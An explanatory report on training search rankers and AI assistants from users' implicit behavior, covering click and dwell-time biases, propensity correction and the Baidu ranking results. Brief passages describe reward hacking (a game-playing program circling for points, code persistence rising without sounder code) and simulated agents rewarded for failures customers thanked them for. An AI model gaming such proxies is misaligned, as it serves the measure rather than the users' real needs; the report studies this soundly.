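# Learning from expert users' behavior, and where it misrepresents what they need

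## What is being observed, and what is it taken to show?

Implicit feedback is evidence about the quality of a system's output, drawn from what users do as they work. A search engine logs which result a person opens, prescribing software logs whether a doctor overrode a warning, and an AI assistant logs whether the user copied the answer, rewrote it or asked again. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a survey answer. Developers train later versions of their systems on both. When the user is a doctor, a lawyer or a programmer, the log can look like free expert advice, though the user didn't intend to give any.

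The idea of learning from users' behavior comes from information retrieval, the study of search. For decades, researchers in the field asked searchers to mark which documents were relevant and used the marks to improve the results. Kelly and Teevan, in *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference*, wrote that marking documents takes users a good deal of effort and that they often cannot see the benefit. Observing their behavior requires no extra effort from them. Oard and Kim, in *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior*, conceded that an action may be only indirectly related to how useful a document was, but thought the quantity of such evidence might make up for that.

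Chat assistants also receive few ratings. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, put the share of users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down at 1–3%. In 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese assistant, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, found that users pressed the dislike button 65 times and repeated questions 10,337 times. Developers could ask for ratings more often, but asking disrupts the user, as Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*.

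### The signals

A signal is a kind of recorded behavior that a developer turns into a number or label for training. These are the main signals, each with its usual interpretation and another possible cause.

| Signal | What the software records | Usual reading | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | The user opens a result | It looked relevant | It stood first in the list |
| Dwell time | The time between opening a page or answer and leaving it | A long stay means interest | The text was hard to follow |
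| Copy | The user copies some of the text | It was useful | The user wants to check it elsewhere |
| Edit | The user changes the system's text | The changed part was wrong | House style |
| Acceptance | The user takes a suggestion into the work, for instance by pressing Tab on proposed code | The suggestion was right | Repairing it was quicker than starting afresh |
| Persistence | Accepted material is still in the work after a set time | It was sound | Nobody has looked at it since |
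| Follow-up message | The user writes again | A complaint or a rephrased question means the answer failed | The work has moved on to its next step |
| Override | A professional goes ahead despite a warning | The warning did not apply | The professional dismisses every warning |
| Abandonment | The user leaves and does nothing more | The answer failed | The answer was enough |

Oard and Kim sorted such behaviors by purpose: examining a document, keeping it, referring to it or annotating it. Kelly and Teevan added creating new material. The purpose can be hard to identify, because people print a page to keep it, to read it more comfortably or to hand it to a colleague. In one experiment that Oard and Kim describe, every journal article that readers printed was relevant, but many of those articles had been on screen only briefly, so a system that relied on reading time alone would have underrated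 them. Sharing is just as ambiguous in a chat assistant. Hong and colleagues note that a user may share an answer because they like it or to complain about it.

### From log to model

Somebody has to write the rule that turns an action into a label. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes one for a plugin that proposes code as a programmer types. The plugin reports an acceptance if the programmer presses Tab, and a rejection if ten seconds pass without a Tab or the programmer edits something else. A programmer who spends eleven seconds checking the proposal before accepting it is therefore recorded as having rejected it.

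Developers then use the labels to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, and a training program gives it a numerical score, called a reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score can come directly from the user's action, as in the plugin, or from a reward model, a second model that developers first train to predict what users prefer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) work on this two-stage version in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*.

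Once a new model is deployed, its users generate the next log. The company Cursor runs this loop on Composer, the model in its code editor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe one cycle, which takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from users' sessions, turns them into rewards, updates the model's weights, checks the result against its test suites and releases it. They compared versions on live users and reported that Composer's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Both figures are also behavioral signals, so they show that users reacted differently to the new version but are only indirect evidence of whether the code was better.

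Persistence here is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the soundness of the code. Developers need proxies because nobody can inspect every piece of accepted code. This becomes a problem when training optimizes heavily for persistence, because persistence can increase without the code becoming sounder.

One form of that trouble is reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way that does not serve the purpose the reward was meant to measure. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, describes a program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing computer game. It went in circles, scoring highly, and never finished the race.

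### A tax lawyer's twenty seconds

Suppose a tax lawyer asks an assistant whether a ruling covers a client's sale of a business. The assistant answers in four paragraphs. She copies two sentences and leaves after 20 seconds, without rating the answer or sending another message.

How much that record shows about the lawyer depends on the rule used to interpret it. Wang and colleagues model a copy as a product, Y = Y* × T, where Y is 1 if the user copies the answer and 0 otherwise, Y* is 1 if the user likes it, and T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on liking it. A missing copy then proves little, because Y is 0 for a user who dislikes the answer and also for one who likes it but doesn't act on that. A copy requires both factors to be 1, so the model assumes that a lawyer who copies an answer likes it. That assumption would fail if she copied a sentence to show a colleague how wrong it was.

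Her 20 seconds are no easier to interpret. Kelly and Teevan report a 1994 study of eight people reading newsgroup messages, in which the best cut-off for identifying interesting articles was a reading time of 20 seconds. It identified 30% of the interesting articles, and 70% of the articles it identified were interesting. Hong and colleagues flag an answer as skimmed, and count this against it, when the next message arrives within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the answer. For answers longer than 200 characters, any message that meets the first condition also meets the second. So if the lawyer had sent a new question after 20 seconds instead of leaving, the rule would have counted it against the answer, unless the language model that double-checks these cases rejected the flag.

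At least three stories fit what she did.

The answer may have served her well. The two sentences stated what the ruling decided, and pasting them into her memo finished the job. In that case, rewarding the answer teaches the model a good lesson, which is to put a clear, quotable statement of the law where a busy reader will find it.

She may instead have given up because the answer discussed the wrong tax year, and copied the two sentences that named the ruling so that she could look it up in a legal database. If the developer counts copies as successes, the model learns to write more answers like the one that failed her. Counting quick exits as failures would classify this case correctly but misclassify the previous one.

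She may instead have already known the answer and copied the two sentences to save typing. In that case, her copying them is fairly good evidence that they were correct, because she would have noticed a mistake. It is no evidence about the other three and a half paragraphs, which she skipped. A model rewarded for the whole exchange could learn that users do well without reasons and caveats. Omitting them may not harm her, but it is risky for a later user who cannot tell a correct statement of the law from one that only sounds correct.

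An action, then, depends on what the user needs and also on what the system showed, how much effort the other possible actions would have taken, what the user believes, habit, and the incentives of the workplace. The first of these influences is easy to see in the data of Chang and colleagues, who recorded the mouse and eye movements of 59 paid online workers reading chatbot answers. With two answers side by side, the workers read the left one faster than the right. Their mouse followed their eyes closely on long answers and only weakly on short ones, because a long answer had to be scrolled. A developer who took the mouse for a measure of interest would partly be measuring the size of the text box. (Search engineers have ways of correcting clicks for an item's place on the page.)

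The same need would produce different logs in different circumstances, and the logs seldom record the other influences on a user's behavior. A lawyer with a memo open in the next window can easily copy from an answer, while someone chatting about a holiday has little reason to, even if the answer pleased them. The lawyer may believe the answer is right because the last ten were. If her firm requires a quotation in every memo, she will copy one whether or not she needs it. She may also have less reason to hurry if the firm bills by the hour than if it charges a fixed fee.

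### Behavior, wants and needs

Discussions of user data often conflate four things. The first is what the lawyer does, which is copy two sentences. The second is what she wants at that moment, such as something to paste before a noon deadline. The third is what she would want on reflection, which may differ. If a later decision had narrowed the ruling, she would want to know despite the deadline. The fourth is what serves the task, which is advice that holds up when the tax authority examines the sale. That examination may be a year away and may never be recorded in the assistant's log.

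From here on, "need" means what would serve the user's task and considered goals, judged with full information and by its results. This covers the last two of the four. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* similarly distinguishes between the preferences that behavior reveals, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, and the person's interests. Gabriel objects to stopping at revealed preferences because people choose badly for many reasons, including ignorance. Revealed preferences also pose a formal difficulty, because many different goals can explain the same behavior.

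Behavior is still useful evidence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences carry information about those things and can serve as proxies for them, but are not themselves the target. The method in *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) rests on a similarly modest premise that when users intervene in a conversation, they are, on average, trying to make the next response more satisfying to themselves. That seems right about what users want, but it leaves open what happens when a user is satisfied and mistaken.

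*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) isolates that case in a simulation. Small language models worked by day as customer-service agents and trained each night on the attempts accepted by a judge, a separate model that read the customers' reactions. The customers, also simulated, could see the conversation but not the database that showed whether the agent had done what they asked. The judge read the reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The customers were sincere but did not know the agent had failed. Our lawyer would be in the same position if the answer left out the later decision and she did not know of it.

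The best case for watching people rather than asking them comes from *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), which compared the two. In the study, 267 adults in the United States chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent given the choices predicted 74% of the same people's later choices, while an agent given the instructions predicted 71%. Two observed choices were enough to match the instructions. The small gap arose largely because people had difficulty putting their preferences into words. Instructions that an AI wrote for them did about as well as the choices. The result still counts against assuming that developers should simply ask.

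In the experiment, the prizes and odds were on the screen, so no lottery had a hidden defect, and success was measured by what people chose next. The results support using behavior as a guide to what users want, but provide no evidence about needs that users cannot see.

### Experts and experienced users

In this report, an expert is someone with deep knowledge of the task's subject, and an experienced user is someone who has used a particular tool a great deal, whether or not they know the subject. A tax lawyer on her first morning with an AI assistant is an expert but not an experienced user. A clerk who has used it daily for two years is experienced but may not be an expert. Both may work fast, the lawyer because she knows the law and the clerk because he knows which phrasings get a usable reply. A developer can estimate experience by counting sessions in a log, but expertise is much harder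 to identify there unless someone has supplied a job title.

Experts' data is attractive because experts can judge the content. Chang and colleagues deliberately gave their workers topics that people have heard of but do not know well, and remark that the chatbots' answers usually held no errors obvious to such readers. Models given only the text of the questions and answers could predict which answer a worker preferred about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding reading and mouse traces raised that to 64%. The workers' preferences can hardly have reflected mistakes they were in no position to notice. A tax lawyer reading about tax might notice such mistakes. A developer would have to pay her for days of work to judge a thousand answers, whereas the log of her ordinary week costs next to nothing and contains real questions with something at stake. Jackson and colleagues make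 a related point about realism, that it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer.

But developers cannot always have this data. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company may train its Claude models on new or resumed chats and coding sessions from personal accounts if the user allows it. Anthropic says it hopes this will improve skills such as coding, analysis and reasoning. The change does not cover services under its commercial terms, such as Claude for Work. A lawyer's chats can therefore be used for training under these terms if she consents on her personal account, but not if she uses her firm's commercial account. This can create a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the recorded people or tasks differ from the unrecorded ones. If lawyers keep client work on the firm's account, the training data will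 over-represent the professional questions they felt free to ask on their own accounts.

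## What does a click show, and how far can its bias be corrected?

Learning to rank is the branch of machine learning that puts search results in order. A model is trained on many queries, each with a set of documents labeled for relevance. It learns to score each document for a query, and the search engine sorts its results by that score. The labels traditionally came from paid annotators, who often grade documents from 0 to 4. Annotators are expensive and search engines collect clicks anyway, so researchers were already training models on clicks in the 1990s.

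The easy way to learn from clicks is to count every clicked result as relevant. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tested that assumption in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*. Their study is small and more than twenty years old, but it recorded what people looked at as well as what they clicked, which an ordinary search log does not.

### What students looked at and what they clicked

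In the first phase, 34 Cornell undergraduates searched Google to answer ten everyday questions while a camera followed their eyes. They had to find the route map for Greyhound buses, for example, and the location of the tallest mountain in New York. The students wrote their own queries. Five other people, the judges, then saw the same results in shuffled order and ranked them by how promising the abstracts looked (the title, snippet and address that Google shows for each page). When two judges both had a preference between two results, they agreed 89.5% of the time.

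In the second phase, 22 more students answered the same questions through a proxy server that could alter Google's results page. One group got Google's normal ranking, another got it with the top two results swapped, and a third got the whole list reversed. None of the students suspected any manipulation. The eye tracker produced usable data for 29 students in the first phase and 16 in the second, so the eye-movement comparisons between groups rest on five or six people in each group.

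The clicks carried information about relevance. The mean rank of a clicked result was 2.66 in the normal ranking and 4.03 in the reversed one, so students went further down when the good results were at the bottom. But position also strongly affected their clicks. If they had clicked the same documents in both rankings, the mean rank in a reversed list of ten would have been about 8.3.

Part of the reason is position bias. Users see higher results more often, so they click them more often, whatever their quality. The students looked at the top two results almost equally often, and at each of the next few less often than the one above it. Attention dropped again around the sixth or seventh result, where they had to scroll.

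Students clicked the first result far more often than the second even though they looked at both, so visibility alone does not explain their clicks. Judges sometimes rated the second result higher than the first. In searches where a student clicked exactly one of the top two, students using the normal ranking chose the higher-rated result 19 times out of 20 when it was first, but only 2 times out of 7 when it was second. In the swapped ranking, they chose it 15 times out of 16 when it was first and 7 times out of 17 when it was second. Joachims and colleagues called this trust bias, meaning that people click a highly ranked result because the search engine ranked it highly. In a longer account of the same study, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues more cautiously concluded that position influences the decision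 to click. They offered trust as a conjecture about why, and habit would produce the same pattern of clicks.

They also found a quality bias, meaning that students clicked on less relevant results when the list was worse. Judges had ranked the results by relevance, with 1 as the most relevant. The 2005 paper put the mean judged rank of clicked results at 2.67 in the normal order and 3.27 in the reversed order. The longer account, which compares slightly different sets of searches, gives 2.10 and 2.45. In both, clicks depend on the alternatives on the page, so clicks from two different pages don't mean the same thing.

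It therefore makes sense to turn clicks into comparisons within a page. Joachims and colleagues tried five rules for this. Suppose a user sees seven results and clicks the third, then the first, then the fifth. The table shows the preferences each rule would produce from these clicks, and how often that rule's preferences matched the judges' in the experiment.

| Rule | Inferred preferences in the example | Match with judges of abstracts, first phase | Match with judges of abstracts, second phase | Match with judges of full pages, second phase |
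|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked over skipped above | 3 over 2; 5 over 2; 5 over 4 | 80.8% | 83.1% | 78.2% |
| Last click over skipped above | 5 over 2; 5 over 4 | 83.1% | 83.8% | 80.9% |
| Later click over earlier click | 1 over 3; 5 over 3; 5 over 1 | 67.2% | 46.9% | 64.3% |
| Clicked over skipped just above | 3 over 2; 5 over 4 | 82.3% | 81.6% | 80.7% |
| Clicked over unclicked just below | 1 over 2; 3 over 4; 5 over 6 | 84.1% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
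| *Two judges with each other* | | *89.5%* | *82.5%* | *86.4%* |

"Clicked over skipped above" works because people mostly read down the list, so someone who clicked the third result had probably seen the second and passed it over. The rule remained accurate when the rankings were swapped (79.6%) and reversed (83.0%). "Clicked over unclicked just below" has the highest accuracy in the first phase, but that figure overstates its value because its preferences always agree with the existing order. A user who blindly clicked the top result every time would have given it an accuracy of 62.4%. Training on it would mostly teach a model to keep its current ranking.

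The longer account adds a rule for searches that got no clicks, which made up about 40% of the queries in the second phase. If a student then reworded the query and clicked a result, Joachims and colleagues inferred that this result was better than the top result of the abandoned search. These inferences matched the judgments of full pages 85.4% of the time, about as often as the judges agreed with each other.

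The study's participants were students who used search engines several times a week and looked up facts that anyone could check. They were experienced users but not experts. The study doesn't show whether clicks differ among specialists, such as the researchers and doctors whose clicks help train the ranking of the medical search engine PubMed.

### Dividing by the chance of being seen

"Clicked over skipped above" has a practical drawback. It learns nothing from a click on the first result, since there is nothing above to skip, and that is where clicks are most common. Later researchers therefore tried to keep every click and correct for how visible the result was. The usual starting point is the examination model:

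P(click) = P(the user looks at that rank) × P(the user judges the document relevant)

Researchers call the first factor the propensity. The model assumes that the propensity depends only on the rank, and that once the user has looked, whether they click depends only on the document.

Inverse propensity weighting follows in a few lines. Let o be 1 if the user looked at a result and 0 if not. Let r be 1 if the user would judge it relevant on looking, and 0 if not. Under the model, the click is c = o × r. Write p for the propensity, the probability that o is 1. Now divide each click by p and take the average over many users:

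E[c / p] = E[o] × r / p = p × r / p = r

The propensity is the probability that a user looks at a result. Dividing each click by the propensity cancels it and leaves the judgement the user would have made if they had seen the result. With a propensity of 0.2, each click counts as five, one for the user who clicked and four for users who would have clicked but never looked that far.

In training, the developer applies the same weight to the model's error on each clicked document. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) shows, as a step in a proof, that the expected total of these weighted errors equals the error over all the relevant documents, clicked or not. "Unbiased" here means that the two match on average, which requires that the examination model is true, the propensities are right and none of them is zero.

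In an invented example, two documents each appear 1,000 times, one always at rank 1 and the other always at rank 5.

| | Clicks | Raw click rate | Propensity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document at rank 1 | 300 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Document at rank 5 | 80 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

Judged by raw clicks, the first document looks almost four times as good as the second. After correction, the second is ahead, and a model trained on the weighted clicks would learn to rank it higher.

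The example also shows that such a reversal can be fragile. If the true propensity at rank 5 were 0.25 instead of 0.2, the corrected rate would be 0.32 and the original order would stand. Even if both propensities are exactly right, the gap between 0.33 and 0.40 is only about one and a half standard errors, because dividing by 0.2 also multiplies the random variation in the click rate by five. Developers can make corrected rates steadier by setting a minimum propensity, such as 0.1, but this undercounts clicks on results that users hardly ever reach.

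### Where the propensities come from

A search engine cannot track its users' eyes, so the developer has to infer the propensities from clicks. The cleanest way is to swap results at random. Suppose the same document gets 270 clicks per 1,000 showings at rank 1 and 60 at rank 5. Its relevance has not changed, so the ratio of 4.5 must come from the position. These ratios are enough for ranking. However, the swaps deliberately give some users a worse page.

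Existing logs may contain swaps that nobody planned for this purpose, for example because the company was comparing two rankings. Researchers call using these swaps "intervention harvesting". The alternative is to estimate propensity and relevance together. A common design is the two-tower model, in which one neural network takes the query and document as input and another takes only the position. The system combines their outputs to predict clicks during training. The developer then drops the position network and ranks with the query-document network.

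A propensity estimated from clicks reflects more than the probability that someone looks at a result. In the student experiment, people looked at the top two results about equally but clicked the first far more. Propensities from eye tracking would correct almost none of that gap. Propensities from random swaps would correct some of it, since they measure every effect of position on clicks. They would correct all of it only if position multiplied the clicks on every document by the same factor. If trust mainly adds clicks to poor results at the top, no single propensity per rank can be right for both good and poor documents.

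A deeper problem with joint estimation is that different combinations of position bias and relevance can predict the same clicks. Suppose document A always appears at rank 1 and gets clicks in 30% of showings, while document B always appears at rank 2 and gets clicks in 10%. The two may be equally relevant, with users looking at rank 1 three times as often, or users may look at both ranks equally often and be three times as likely to judge A relevant. Both explanations predict these click rates exactly, so more sessions with the same ranking would not distinguish them. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. Showing B at rank 1 would distinguish them, because B's click rate would rise to 30% if only position matters and stay at 10% if only relevance does.

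*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows when two-tower models avoid this problem. It is enough that documents seen at more than one rank link all the ranks, with one document seen at both ranks 1 and 2, another at both 2 and 3, and so on. If every document stays at one rank, similar documents at different ranks can provide the links instead, as long as the model gives similar documents similar scores. In simulations built on data from Bing, a model with a separate relevance value for every document failed to recover the position effect from a fixed ranking, but recovered it once some of the rankings were random. Models that used the documents' features recovered it without any randomness, though under very favourable conditions.

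They also explained why two-tower models in earlier work got worse as the search engine supplying the clicks got better. If the model describes users correctly, the quality of the old ranking does no harm. If it doesn't, a strong ranking can make its errors worse. The old system may also have placed documents using information that the new model lacks, such as a business rule. The new model then can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the missing information. Adding features reduces such mistakes, but it also makes documents less alike, which reduces the overlap needed for the estimate. Weighting by how often each document appeared at each rank reduced the damage in the simulations, but only where the ranking had varied.

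Click bias is likely to be harder to correct in specialist search tools. A legal database with a few thousand users, unusual queries and a stable ranking will have few natural swaps in the order of results, and its owner may be reluctant to show lawyers shuffled results.

### The test on Baidu's logs

Academic researchers had tested these corrections mostly on simulated clicks, generated by programs that followed something like the examination model. Then a team released logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu, which made a harder test possible. The dataset has over 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022 and 397,572 query-document pairs that annotators graded from 0 to 4, so researchers can train on the clicks and check the resulting ranking against the grades. The team compared four corrections with raw clicks and found no significant overall benefit.

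Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, 2024) had reasons to distrust that result. The original experiments used propensities copied from a software toolkit, not estimated from Baidu's logs. More than a fifth of the documents were placeholders. Most seriously, a random ordering scored better than every model in the original comparison. So they cleaned the data, trained their own language model on the clicks, and used its output in smaller ranking models tuned on about 1.8 million sessions.

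The scores below are those smaller models' discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results, which adds up the annotators' grades and gives less weight to lower ranks. Higher is better. The first three rows differ in whether the model learns from single documents, from the whole list, or from pairs of documents weighted by how much swapping them would matter.

| What the model learns from | Raw clicks | Corrected clicks |
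|---|---|---|
| Single documents | 7.55 | 7.44 to 7.66, depending on the method |
| The whole list | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| Weighted pairs | 8.23 | 8.22 |
| *Random order* | *6.69* | |
| *BM25, no training on clicks* | *9.54* | |

Switching from single documents to weighted pairs raised the score by 0.7, while correcting for position changed it by at most about 0.1 and sometimes lowered it. Applying the corrections while training the language model itself had larger but mostly harmful effects. The best model learned from whole lists of raw clicks and scored 8.48, and inverse propensity weighting lowered that to 7.45.

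More surprisingly, BM25 beat every click-trained model in the study. BM25 is a formula from the 1990s that scores a document by how often it contains the words of the query, with more weight for rare words and an adjustment for document length. Some of the click-trained models had the BM25 score among their inputs, yet they ranked documents worse than BM25 alone.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had already run into this with *THUIR at WSDM Cup 2023 Task 1*, their entry in a competition on the same data. Their click-trained model's score stayed at about 7.0 while its click predictions kept improving. Plain BM25 with default settings scored 9.42, enough for a place in the top three. The team suspected a bug in the organisers' training code, which could explain their weak model. It is a poor explanation for the later result, since Hager and colleagues wrote new code and trained their models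 from scratch.

### Why correction helped so little

Position bias was almost certainly present. Estimates from harvested swaps and from joint estimation both indicated that it was strong, and every correction that Hager and colleagues could test on click prediction made the model better at it. The corrections worked as intended, but the rankings did not clearly improve by the annotators' standard.

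Position may be only a small part of what distorts clicks. Users may also be influenced by neighbouring results or by their trust in the search engine. Hager and colleagues doubt that this is a sufficient explanation, because the simple correction still helped somewhat in earlier simulations with more complicated users. They also think a failure of identifiability is unlikely, because their different estimates agreed. However, they acknowledge that documents probably changed rank for hidden reasons and not at random. A hidden reason could bias all the estimates in the same direction, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems.

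The training and test data also differed. The log contains only results that Baidu had placed in its top ten, most of them at least roughly on topic. The annotators graded documents drawn from the top thousand candidates, many of them presumably much worse. A model trained only to make fine distinctions between good results learns little about rejecting bad ones, whereas counting shared words rejects them quite well. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, found some support for this. When they added irrelevant documents to the training data, click-trained models got better both at rejecting bad results and at ordering good ones, though they had verified only ten of the added documents by hand. If this difference in data accounts for much of BM25's lead, the Baidu result is weaker evidence against clicks than it first appears.

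For expert users, the most important possibility is that they and the annotators want different things. A user may be in the middle of several searches, know what they have already read, and need something to act on, while an annotator sees a query and a document. Hager and colleagues call the annotators experts but do not describe them as specialists in the subjects of the queries. Suppose a doctor searches for the dose of a drug in kidney failure. The top grades are supposed to reflect timeliness and authority as well as topic, but an annotator without medical training may not know that the guideline changed last year. A model that had learned from doctors' clicks to prefer the new guideline would then get a lower score. The data don't show how often this happens. Both the grade and the click are proxies for the user's need, and when they disagree it is not obvious which to believe.

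### Later attempts

Several teams have since tried richer models of the user. In the Baidu sessions that Yu and colleagues studied for their work on query-level propensity, about two thirds of those with any click had exactly one, and only 1.2% had more than two. People stop when they have what they need, so a user can look at a relevant result and not click it, which the examination model rules out. Yu and colleagues therefore added a third factor to the model, the probability that a list gets a click at all. On a scale from 0 to 1, raw clicks gave a ranking score of 0.495, ordinary inverse propensity weighting 0.493 and their method 0.502, a small but real gain. All three beat BM25, which scored 0.477, but the models' inputs included a relevance score from an already trained language model, so this does not show that clicks alone would have been enough.

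Another approach is to replace clicks with labels from a language model. Yu and colleagues trained rankers on each and tested them against human grades. Across all Baidu queries, training on the language model's labels gave better results (0.631 to 0.606). Clicks were slightly ahead on common queries (0.627 to 0.620) but well behind on rare ones (0.571 to 0.621). Their explanation is that a common query already returns many pages on the right topic, and clicks help pick out the authoritative and well-made ones, which is hard for a language model to do from the text. Rare queries get too few clicks to learn from. Professional questions are often rare, so clicks may be weakest where a specialist tool would most need them.

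*Control function* methods take an approach from economics to correcting position bias. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) tests one such method on three standard benchmarks and real-world logs from Baidu. The method first predicts the rank at which a document should appear. It then gives the difference between that and the actual rank to the model that learns from clicks, so that the model can separate the effect of placement from that of the document. A later summary, *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (2026), reports that the method produces better rankings than existing corrections on both benchmark and industrial data. It also warns that a developer who chooses between models by how well they fit raw clicks can pick the worse one, because the clicks used for checking have the same position bias as those used for training.

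Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, argue that existing methods mostly correct for position and cannot measure how much bias is left. The paper's method estimates how much information about the biases remains in the model's relevance scores and penalises it during training. This improved rankings on standard benchmarks, especially where position and trust bias acted together.

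None of this separates skilled users from others. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) points out that the Baidu dataset has no information about who was searching. That matters if specialists read results differently. Suppose users look at rank 5 with an average probability of 0.2, but specialists do so with a probability of 0.5. A specialist's click there should count as two clicks, but the standard correction would count it as five.

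### Results that users saw and misjudged

Propensity weighting corrects for unequal exposure. If a good document sits at rank 5 and few people get that far, the method can give more weight to the clicks of those who do. It cannot help a document that users had no chance of seeing, because it would have to divide by a propensity of zero. The only remedy is to show the document to some users.

The correction also can't fix a poor choice between results that users did see. Suppose a hundred tax lawyers search for a ruling, and all look at the top two results. One is a law firm's clear summary, written before a later decision narrowed the ruling. The other is that later decision, which has an off-putting title. Sixty lawyers open the summary and twenty open the decision. Every lawyer looked at both results, so both propensities are 1 and the correction changes nothing. The model learns that the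 summary is three times as good, and more clicks of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise.

The student experiment contains a mild version of this. People choose a result from its abstract, before they have seen the page, and most of the click rules agreed a little less with judges who had read the pages than with judges who had read only the abstracts. For "later click over earlier click", agreement instead rose from 46.9% with the abstract judges to 64.3% with the page judges. The difference was not statistically significant, but Joachims and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for it. A misleading abstract attracts a click, and the user then comes back and picks something else. A lawyer who notices that the summary is out of date may leave the same pattern in the log, but one who doesn't notice has no reason to go back.

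## Do experts' clicks and reading times mean the same as other people's?

Search engines can also record dwell time, which is how long a user stays on a page after clicking. Developers have long used it to judge whether a click satisfied the user, taking a long stay as a good sign. Most of the evidence for this comes from ordinary searchers. Experts may behave differently, because they can be very quick when a page is right and very slow when they doubt it.

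### Where the 30-second rule comes from

In early evidence from news, the newsgroup readers in the 1994 study spent longer on articles that interested them. Later research on news reading and general browsing found much the same. Reading time suits news as a signal of interest because people read news for its own sake and can stop when they get bored. Someone with a task to finish also stops when they find the answer, which may be in the first line.

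In *Display Time as Implicit Feedback*, Kelly and Belkin (2004) tested the signal on people's own tasks. They gave seven PhD students laptops with logging software for a fourteen-week semester. Each week the students sorted pages they had viewed by task and rated each page's usefulness for that task from 1 to 7. They named the tasks themselves, which ranged from dissertation research to buying a mandolin. In all, they rated nearly 5,000 pages.

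Kelly and Belkin found no general relationship between the time students spent on a page and how useful they found it. Only one of the seven students spent significantly different amounts of time on pages with different ratings. For five of them, time varied significantly with the task. For example, one student kept news pages open longer than shopping pages, and another kept news pages open longer than pages about jobs. Some students were also consistently slower than others, whatever they thought of the page.

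Seven students are too few to generalise from, as Kelly and Belkin acknowledge. But the students rated pages for their own tasks, which is rare in this research. Every student's average rating was above the middle of the scale, while most pages stayed on screen for less than ten seconds. A rule that required a long viewing time would have rejected many pages that the students found useful.

Reading time was also hard to measure in the study. The logging software sometimes crashed, so Kelly and Belkin tried to fill the gaps with times from a server that handled the laptops' web traffic. For the 2,776 pages with both measurements, the correlation was 0.013, which is practically zero. Search engines have a similar problem because they usually record only the click and the user's next action on the results page. *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction*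 gives the example of a search for "Garfield" in which the browser would record 40 seconds and the search engine 145, because the search engine's figure includes everything the user did before returning to the results. If a patient interrupts a doctor ten seconds into an article, the search engine may record ten minutes of reading.

The best-known threshold comes from Fox and colleagues (2005), who used a browser add-on to ask searchers how satisfied they were and compared the answers with their behavior. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) reports that this work found a strong correlation between search behavior and satisfaction, and credits it with the common rule that a stay of 30 seconds or more means a satisfied click. This doesn't flatly contradict Kelly and Belkin, because Fox and colleagues combined dwell time with other behavior,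 such as how the session ended, and time may help in combination even if it is of little use alone.

### Adjusting the threshold to the page and the task

The 30-second rule can be wrong in both directions, as two clicks from Kim and colleagues' data show. Someone searching for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" spent 55 seconds on a difficult medical page, and the judges rated the click as dissatisfied. Someone looking for a side dish to go with chicken parmesan spent 19 seconds on an easy page, and the judges rated that click as satisfied.

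One remedy is to vary the threshold. White and Kelly (2006) compared algorithms that adapted it to the task, the user or both. *Personalizing Information Retrieval Using Task Features* reports that adapting it to the task improved the results. A search engine seldom has information about the task, so Kim and colleagues used information it does have, such as the query's topic and the page's reading level.

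The researchers took 91,000 clicks from a commercial search engine's logs and labeled a click as dissatisfied if the user then reworded the query, and as satisfied otherwise. They grouped the clicks by type of page and query, then estimated how dwell times were distributed among the satisfied and dissatisfied clicks in each group. The threshold is the dwell time beyond which a visit is more typical of satisfied clicks than of dissatisfied ones. It was about 160 seconds for easy pages, 175 for moderate ones and more than 200 for difficult ones. On difficult pages, dissatisfied users most often left after a little over 50 seconds, so many of their clicks would have counted as satisfied under the 30-second test.

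These thresholds look high partly because Kim and colleagues had balanced the data to contain equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks. The odds that a click with dwell time *t* was satisfied are:

odds of satisfaction = (how common *t* is among satisfied clicks ÷ how common *t* is among dissatisfied clicks) × (share satisfied ÷ share dissatisfied)

The last factor, the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied clicks, is 1 in balanced data. In a separate sample, human judges rated 82.8% of clicks as satisfied, which would make the ratio 0.828 ÷ 0.172, or about 4.8. A click would then probably be satisfied even if its dwell time were four times as common among dissatisfied clicks. The right threshold therefore depends on how often users succeed, and experts searching in their own field may succeed more often than others.

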